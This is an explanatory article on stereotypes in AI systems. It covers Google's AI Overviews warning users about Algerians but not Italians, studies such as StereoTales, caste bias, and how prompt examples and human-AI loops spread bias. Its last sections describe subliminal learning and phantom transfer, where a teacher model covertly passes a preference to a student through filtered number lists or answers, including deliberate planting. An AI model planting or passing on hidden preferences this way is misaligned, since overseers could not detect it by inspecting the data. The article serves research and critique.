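Google paused Gemini's pictures of people in 2024 after complaints about race. In August 2026 it faced complaints about AI Overviews, the computer-written summaries above the links in its search results. On 23 August the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches. She first typed the French for "I am alone with an Italian". Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, an article for the technology site Next, reports that the summary included advice to enjoy the Italian charm but to trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. She then changed "Italian" to "Algerian". The new summary gave the numbers for the police and for emergency text messages by its second sentence.

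Adil (2026) writes in *« Je suis seule avec un Algérien »* that other users then varied the man's religion, first name or skin colour as well as his nationality. These users reported warnings about Africans, Arabs and Muslims, and suggestions to talk about food or tourism with Europeans and North Americans.

### When it began and when it stopped

On 20 August, Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed a Reddit user's finding in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*, a report for the news site Futurism. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the summary recommended locking the door and calling the emergency services if the user felt unsafe. Google replied to the complaints on X the same day, according to *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, a Euronews report (Hajdari, 2026). Some accounts date the discovery to the French video, which appeared three days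 later.

The reports also differ on when the answers changed. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), published on 23 August, states that searches naming a nationality became neutral after Futurism contacted Google. But the French video appeared the same day, and French media were still reporting warnings on 25 August. In HuffPost's tests, cited by Hajdari, the same prompts produced generic replies or requests for more context by 26 August. These accounts are compatible if Google corrected English searches first and French ones a few days later, but its public statements don't confirm that.

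### What other testers found

The local newspaper Charente Libre tried the sentence in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, changing only the man's origin. *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026), an article on the Moroccan news site Bladi.net, describes the answers.

| Man named in the search | Main content of the answer |
|---|---|
| Moroccan | An "uncomfortable situation", with numbers for the police and a helpline for women facing violence |
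| Algerian | Advice to find a well-lit place or an open shop and alert a friend or relative, with emergency numbers |
| Nigerian | Advice to go to a public place or a room that locks, and not to share bank details, money or identity papers |
| Spaniard | A Spanish phrase for suggesting a coffee or a beer |
| Salvadoran | "An excellent opportunity" to discover another culture, perhaps by discussing volcanoes |
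| Mexican | A question about whether the situation was romantic, friendly or professional |
| Frenchman | Advice that assumed a romantic meeting or first date |

The answer about a Corsican included the possibility that the user meant a breed of dog. Neither the Salvadoran result nor HuffPost's result for a Haitian fits a simple division between rich Western countries and the rest. The answer about the Haitian was a reminder that nationality made no difference.

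French sentences like this one also reveal that the user is a woman and the other person is a man. That might make a warning more likely, but it can't explain why the results differ for a Moroccan and a Spaniard. The English searches didn't reveal either person's sex and still produced warnings.

Saliou extended the test to the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. All three tended to favour the Western nationalities in the test over several African ones, to varying degrees, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. Gemini responded to the bare statement, whereas ChatGPT and Claude gave a comparable answer only when the tester rephrased it as a direct question. A company that puts a chatbot's answer above search results also removes a safeguard, because people who type a fragment into a search box can get advice about their safety without asking for it.

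A day earlier, Imperatrice (2026) had repeated the experiment with several models and origins in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, for the technology site Numerama. She too reported that naming certain nationalities could make a system such as Gemini treat the user as being in danger.

### Whether it was chance

In a statement quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, Google agreed that the results "aren't what they should be". It added that results varied a lot from search to search and that the warnings weren't unique to any one group.

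A single pair of screenshots is weak evidence that nationality changes the answer. Suppose half of all such searches produced a warning, regardless of nationality. One pair in four would then show a warning for the Algerian and none for the Italian, and people would post those pairs. *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (Mitra, 2026) suggests why results might vary. Mitra, who researches search systems, got the warning for "muslim" but nothing similar for "christian" or "hindu", while other users reported warnings for other religions. Answers probably depend on the user, the place and the time, and Google may also pick at random among several possible answers instead of always using the most likely one.

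However, the results of the press tests mostly differed in the same direction, in two languages and on several products, whereas random variation would have favoured the Italian over the Algerian about as often as the reverse. The tests are good evidence that the group named in the search affected the answer, but poor evidence of how often. Estimating that would require submitting each sentence many times from the same place and counting the warnings.

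### What set off the warnings

The only cause that Google has named for the August answers is the word "alone", which it told Futurism had triggered a safety flag, according to Shopifreaks. Two observations support this explanation. A search about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach, a US city, still produced the warning after the answers about nationalities had become neutral, and even the answer about the Italian mentioned feeling unsafe.

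But "alone" was in every version of the sentence, so it can't by itself explain why the answers differed. Google's account could be true and still leave out the important part, as an invented scoring rule shows. Suppose the software issues a warning at 8 points, and "alone" adds 6, "Algerian" adds 3 and "Italian" adds none. The sentence with "Algerian" scores 9 and the one with "Italian" scores 6. Neither would produce a warning without "alone", but the nationality determines which user gets the police numbers.

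The flag is even less likely to explain the Nigerian answer. A rule that detects physical danger would not normally add advice about bank details, and the user had not mentioned money. That advice almost certainly came from an association between Nigerians and fraud. The model could have picked up the association from its training text or from web pages that Google's system found during the search, since AI Overviews draw on online sources.

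Google had blamed such pages for another answer a few weeks earlier. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that people got different styles of answer depending on whether they asked if it was acceptable to want only a white doctor or only a Black one. Google replied that the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages" and pointed out that the Gemini chatbot didn't answer the same way.

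Retrieved pages may also have influenced the answers in August, at least after the correction. Islam Channel reports that the answer about being alone with a Muslim originally advised users to leave or call 911 if they felt unsafe, but later described the situation as "completely normal, safe, and no different than being alone with anyone else". The new answer also mentioned the controversy over AI Overviews. That controversy was only days old, too recent to be in the model's pretraining data, so the system had probably retrieved news reports about it, unless Google had supplied the information in an instruction. This doesn't show which pages, if any, influenced the original warning.

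Experts Hajdari cites point to stereotypes in the training text as an explanation. Chatbots from three companies gave similar results, which is consistent with this explanation because their models learn from much of the same kind of material. Researchers have traced a link between science and gender to particular texts in the *New York Times*, but nobody has done the same for the Algerian answer.

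Safety training is another possible explanation. If raters reward a chatbot for offering emergency numbers to people who might be in danger, the chatbot has to infer from a few words who those people are, and it may use a stereotype. This would explain how a well-meant precaution became an insult, but it is conjecture. An engineer at Google could test the competing explanations by switching off the flag, then the web search, and running the same sentences through the base model, but outsiders can't because they see only the combined result.

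### 650,000 stories about invented people

A larger experiment had already measured how models associate one personal characteristic with another. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, May 2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model had to invent everything else.

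The researchers used 79 such facts, so each model generated 79 × 36 = 2,844 stories in each language. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand. Three language models then each labeled 19 characteristics of the character in every story, including age, gender, job and education.

To find associations, the team calculated a ratio called lift:

lift = share of characters with trait b among those given fact a / share with trait b among all characters compared

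In the following example, with invented numbers, a model has written 360 stories about members of each of four religions.

| Religion given in the prompt | Stories | Characters working in finance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First religion | 360 | 90 | 25% |
| Other three together | 1,080 | 54 | 5% |
| All four | 1,440 | 144 | 10% |

The lift for the first religion is 25% / 10% = 2.5. Le Jeune and colleagues kept an association if its lift was at least 2 and it was unlikely to arise by chance. Three quarters of the characters from the first religion have other jobs, so a reader of a few stories might not notice the association.

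A trait that more than half of all characters share can never reach the threshold lift of 2. If 60% of all characters were women, for example, even a model that made every nurse a woman would reach a lift of only 100% / 60%, or about 1.7. The measure can therefore detect traits that models give to one group more often than to others, but not a default that they give to nearly everyone.

### Harmful associations in every model

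The method produced 1,580 different associations, many of them harmless, such as the link between old age and retirement. The researchers did not want to decide themselves which ones were harmful, so they recruited 247 people in the UK. Each person rated 50 associations on a five-point scale. About eight people rated each association, and it counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. The raters separately judged whether each pattern was common in real life, because a stereotype can be harmful even when it matches a statistic.

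About 15% of the associations met this standard. The number per model ranged from 20 for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, to 45 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with jobs in finance, and ten linked high income with being Jewish. All 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models.

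Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that users ranked higher on a public leaderboard produced slightly more harmful associations. The researchers think shared pretraining text and similar post-training explain the overlap between different companies' models. That is plausible, but they tested only the models' output and didn't retrain any models.

The team also compared three versions of the instructions. Asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference compared with a neutral prompt. Forbidding stereotypical portrayals tended to reduce the number of associations, including harmful ones. Developers could therefore get some improvement with little effort if they name what to avoid in the instructions.

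### Why a score of 99.7% missed this

These results contrast sharply with those from BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, on which Le Jeune and colleagues cite a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus. Scores that high barely distinguish the leading models, and might lead readers to think that developers have solved the problem.

BBQ questions include "can't be determined" as a possible answer, but a model writing a story has to choose a job for its character. Making one Jewish character a banker isn't wrong in itself, so a grader can find the pattern only by counting across many stories. A high BBQ score is little assurance about how Google will reply to "I am alone with an Algerian", because that query doesn't come with a list of answers either.

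*StereoTales* tested fiction, not advice. A model that often makes immigrants poor in stories won't necessarily warn users about immigrants.

### Different stereotypes in different languages

About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. Models linked living in the countryside with illiteracy almost exclusively in languages they associated with developing countries. Other associations were universal, including links between poverty and disability, and between women and administrative support jobs.

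Some of this variety may come from small samples. Each model wrote only 36 stories per language about each kind of person, which is few enough to miss a moderate association. Suppose an association is equally strong in all ten languages, but the test has only a 15% chance of detecting it in each. If the test detects it in any language, there is about a 78% chance that it does so in only one or two, which would make the association look specific to those languages.

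Missed detections can't easily explain the rest of the pattern, because random omissions would not group languages by region. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations, including one about immigration, even though Dutch belongs to a different language family. Spanish and Portuguese formed a weaker pair, perhaps because models set stories in both languages mainly in Latin America.

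The language of the prompt also affected which groups the harmful associations were about. Models generally produced fewer about the majority group among a language's speakers and more about its protected minorities. Christians were an exception, with more harmful associations in languages where they are the majority. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the label "Christian" leads models to write about a particular kind of Christian, such as, in English, a working-class Latin American immigrant. A company that tests its chatbot only in English could miss many of the stereotypes that a French or Hindi speaker will encounter.

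### Who decides what is harmful

The researchers also gave the rating task to the 23 models. The models ordered the associations much as people did, with a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical order. But they rated stereotypes about immigration status, religion, age, education and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. The paper notes that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training. Developers who use such models to check their products are likely to overlook prejudice against immigrants and spend effort on milder cases involving gender.

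The people in "less harmful than people did" were 247 UK residents, whose ratings also set the standard for stories in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. They may not recognise an insult that would be obvious to readers in Cairo or Delhi. The count of harmful associations could therefore be too low for some languages, and the apparent errors in the models' ratings might change if the comparison used ratings from other countries.

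Most of the team work for Giskard, which sells AI testing and so benefits if customers believe existing tests are inadequate. The researchers have published their code, stories and ratings, so others can check the counts. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) connected the study with the Google episode and described the problem as harder to evaluate, explain and control than it seems.

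### Caste in India

Tests built around American categories leave out some prejudices, such as those based on caste, a hereditary social rank. Brahmins are at the top of the traditional order, and Dalits, whom others once called "untouchable", are at the bottom. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is huge in India* (2025) gave GPT-5 a set of 105 sentences to complete with one group or the other. GPT-5 chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of them, or 76%. It almost never declined to choose, while the older GPT-4o often did.

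The article also describes a Dalit sociologist, Dhiraj Singha, who asked ChatGPT to improve the English in a fellowship application. The chatbot gave him the surname Sharma, which Indians associate with privileged castes. It apparently guessed the name from the "s" in his email address. Sharma is a very common surname, so the model may have picked the most likely name, as in the florist example. Still, if Singha hadn't noticed, he would have applied under a name that concealed his background.

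In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of default. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about weddings and other life events in India, then compared the characters' castes and religions with census figures. Dominant groups made up a far larger share of the characters than of the population. Comparing the stories with the census, rather than with the model's other stories, made it possible to detect a majority default that lift would miss. The researchers also tried asking for more diversity, sometimes repeatedly, but this had only limited and inconsistent effects.

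## Examples passed between people and models

Users who want more diverse output can put examples in the prompt instead of asking for diversity, but the model may also follow patterns in the examples that the users never noticed. Unstated tendencies can also pass from people's judgements to a model and then to other people, or from one model to another.

### Worked examples in a prompt

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by giving it a few film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by one for it to label. Changing only the order of four examples could raise the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

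The model tended to repeat the most common label in the prompt and the label that came last. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. It also tended to answer with words that were common in its pretraining text. When sorting items into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

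To correct this, the researchers replaced the review with "N/A", which expresses no opinion. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. They treated that as the prompt's built-in tilt and divided it out:

corrected score = probability for the real review / probability for "N/A"

Suppose a model gives a review a 60% probability of being positive and a 40% probability of being negative. The corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to negative. This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

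Those figures are now out of date. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of open models, found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions relied less on the most common label. The correction also has a limit, because "N/A" doesn't belong to any social group. If the examples made a model answer yes more often for men and less often for women, the two biases could cancel out for "N/A", and the correction would change nothing.

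### Examples that differ by group

In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) put labelled photographs of skin lesions in prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then asked whether new lesions were malignant. A quarter of the new lesions on each skin type, light and dark, were malignant. When malignant examples were more common for one skin type, the models generally called lesions on that skin type malignant more often, and the gap between the groups reached 30 percentage points. In a similar test with men's and women's chest X-rays, the largest gap was about 10 points. The models recognised skin type much more reliably than they recognised sex from an X-ray, which may explain the difference.

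Balanced examples did not always help. Without examples, GPT-4o treated the two skin types almost equally. When given examples in which both groups had the same rate of malignancy, it called lesions on dark skin malignant about 10 percentage points more often. Gemini had a gap of about 20 points without examples, and balanced examples reduced it slightly. Each group had only 52 test photographs, so a 10-point gap is about five photographs.

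In *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (Hu, Liu and Du, 2024), examples reduced a gap. GPT-3.5 had to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The paper reports the difference and the ratio between the sexes, which together imply these percentages:

| Examples in the prompt | Women predicted to earn over $50,000 | Men predicted to earn over $50,000 | Accuracy |
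|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 38% | 68.6% |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 31% | 48% | 73.1% |
| Women only | 33% | 49% | 73.3% |

Hu and colleagues recommend giving priority to examples from the minority group, but in this test a balanced set achieved most of the improvement.

They also changed the recorded sex in the examples and kept everything else, including jobs and incomes, the same. When they relabelled female examples as male, GPT-3.5 predicted high incomes for women at 59% of the rate for men, down from 71%. Relabelling male examples as female raised the figure from 51% to 59%. The sex recorded in the examples therefore affected GPT-3.5's predictions.

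Copying the most common label can't explain all the results. When the researchers relabelled every woman in the examples as a high earner, GPT-3.5 predicted high incomes for women about half as often as before. But *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023) reports that reversing the labels narrowed GPT-3.5's gaps between groups, though it also made the model significantly less accurate. A user who tries to cancel a bias with deliberately wrong examples can't be sure which way the model's predictions will shift.

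The effect of examples also depends on what a model has already learned. In *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple asked models which of two workers in a sentence a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose the worker in that occupation for "he" than for "she". They then varied the prompt, using 20 to 100 examples that either fitted or contradicted the stereotypes. Some mixtures reduced the bias, but its pattern across occupations still had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the original pattern. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the bias, and would be 1 even if the gap between "he" and "she" had halved for every occupation.

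Newer models that reason before answering can be more sensitive to examples. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups to save from death, such as three Americans or five Nigerians. Some prompts included three earlier choices that all favoured one nationality even though that group was smaller. Those prompts did not explicitly state a preference.

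Reasoning more than tripled the influence of such examples, both on these choices and on questions from BBQ, the multiple-choice stereotype test, with the "can't be determined" option removed. In the life-and-death choices, however, reasoning reduced the influence of emotional appeals, role-play and the user's stated preference by an average of 65%. In their written reasoning, the models often discounted a stated preference on principle but treated examples as evidence of the task's hidden rule, which may explain the difference. After seeing examples that favoured right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and looked for a reason why right-handed people might be worth more.

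A manager who pastes old shortlists into a prompt supplies the same kind of evidence, so a reasoning model may reproduce the bias in those shortlists more faithfully. The effect could be smaller with real applicants, because they differ in more than their group and these models had little other information to use.

### From people to a model and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from people to a model and on to other people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65.33% of new sets as "more sad".

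To find out why the model exaggerated the bias, they trained it again with other labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | "More sad" in the labels | "More sad" in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Correct, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random, with slightly more "more sad" | 50% | 53% | 100% |

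When labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the model makes the fewest errors by always giving the most common answer, as in the florist example. Participants' answers were only partly random, so the model exaggerated their bias less. Labels for offensive posts are also inconsistent, so models trained on them could be prone to the same error.

New participants then judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For another 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers, given before they saw the model's answer for that set, were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.44% in the last 50 sets. The participants had learned the model's bias and were applying it in their own judgments.

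In a comparison chain, a second group of people took the model's place. They studied the first group's answers, then judged new sets and answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. A third group answered "more sad" 50.6% of the time before seeing the second group's answers and 51.45% afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The human-only chain had less biased answers than the other chain, and its participants knew that the answers came from people. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers ran two more versions in which they misled participants about the source of the answers. The table shows the rise in "more sad" answers, in percentage points.

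| Who gave the answers | Participants told it was AI | Participants told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 |

When participants knew whether they were disagreeing with the model or a person, they changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model and 11% of those with a person. The model's stronger bias and participants' belief that it was an AI both seem to have contributed to this difference.

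Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they did not train another model on the new participants' answers, so the experiment covers only one cycle and doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing. The influence can also be beneficial. In a task about moving dots, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate program.

In addition to the experiment with sad faces, the researchers tested a stereotype about social groups. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, and chose again. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. Participants may have taken the pictures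 as a hint about the right answer, and the study did not measure how long the effect lasted.

### Following biased hiring recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct biased advice about job applicants. The 528 US participants screened applicants for 16 jobs, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white and two non-white candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth therefore had to choose either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or the reverse.

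The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias. They set the "moderate" level by having three real language models rank similar résumés, and also tested the reverse of that bias. These are the estimated results for high-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
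| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderately biased advice almost exactly and resisted severely biased advice only a little. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for these jobs when the advice was severely biased against those candidates.

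The advice was easy to follow because the candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting it. The effect would probably be smaller if the candidates clearly differed in quality. Still, employers often rely on human review as a safeguard. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The experiment suggests that reviewers will do little to correct a biased ranking of similar applicants, just as hospital doctors corrected little of the bias in the spending-based risk score.

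Taking an Implicit Association Test before screening seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job. The evidence is weak because none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a preference to another through data that never mentioned it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its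 favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

According to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the original experiments also worked with computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers.

The effect is most reliable when the teacher and student come from the same base model. One proposed explanation is that unrelated words and numbers are linked inside a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the internal change that makes "cat" more likely also raises the probability of 087 from 1% to 1.2%. A teacher that favors cats will then write 087 slightly more often. Training a student with the same starting weights on the teacher's lists can produce the same internal change, which also makes "cat" more likely. In a separately trained model, 087 may be linked to something else, in which case the same lists would not have this effect.

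Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, and a shared base model may not be necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between different base models.

They also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Many developers adapt a model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the preference passed on best with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. In one test, a student model trained with the opening "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that opening was present and in 12.9% when the researchers removed it.

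Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment using the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each adapter. This time, students with the smallest adapters acquired the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights had all been trained. Training all the weights also produced the preference when the student received far more lists. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer when all the weights are trained, using teachers given a preference by directly changing their internal calculations. The effect can therefore occur without adapters, although it depends heavily on how developers train the student.

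### What this means for stereotypes

Subliminal learning shows that developers who train models on text from other models can't be sure of filtering out prejudice by deleting passages that mention a group. The evidence closest to social attitudes comes from a variant called phantom transfer, which Feng and colleagues also studied. Researchers told a teacher model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it answer ordinary requests. They removed any answer that mentioned the subject, and used a second model, told what to look for, to remove answers with subtler signs of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, in some cases from a teacher with a different base model. Later work found that people and models could often detect traces of the preference in those answers, so a better filter might catch more of these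 traces.

A preference can also enter through the selection of genuine data. In logit-linear selection, researchers start with an existing collection of preference data and score each pair of answers by how much a biased instruction would favour the one the rater chose:

score = log(P(chosen) / P(rejected)) with the instruction − log(P(chosen) / P(rejected)) without it

If the chosen answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and three times as likely with it, the score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The researchers keep only the highest-scoring pairs and train a student model on them. The student model can acquire the preference even though nobody has changed an answer or a rating.

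None of these experiments tested a stereotype such as the link between Algerians and danger. The researchers also gave most of the teachers their preferences through explicit instructions, whereas models usually learn stereotypes from large amounts of text. If a teacher learned a stereotype in pretraining, a student with the same base model would already have it, so subliminal learning would add little. If the base models differ, number lists transfer preferences only weakly. Subliminal learning is a greater concern when a teacher acquires a stereotype in post-training, or when someone plants one deliberately, because the stereotype could then spread to other copies of the same base model.

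Ordinary generated text can pass on stereotypes more directly. If Jewish characters disproportionately work in finance across a collection of stories, a student model trained on them could learn that association whatever its base model, even if every story passed a filter. Researchers could test whether number lists can also transmit stereotypes by giving a teacher model a stereotype instead of a favourite animal, then comparing the student's results on StereoSet or matched guise probing before and after training.
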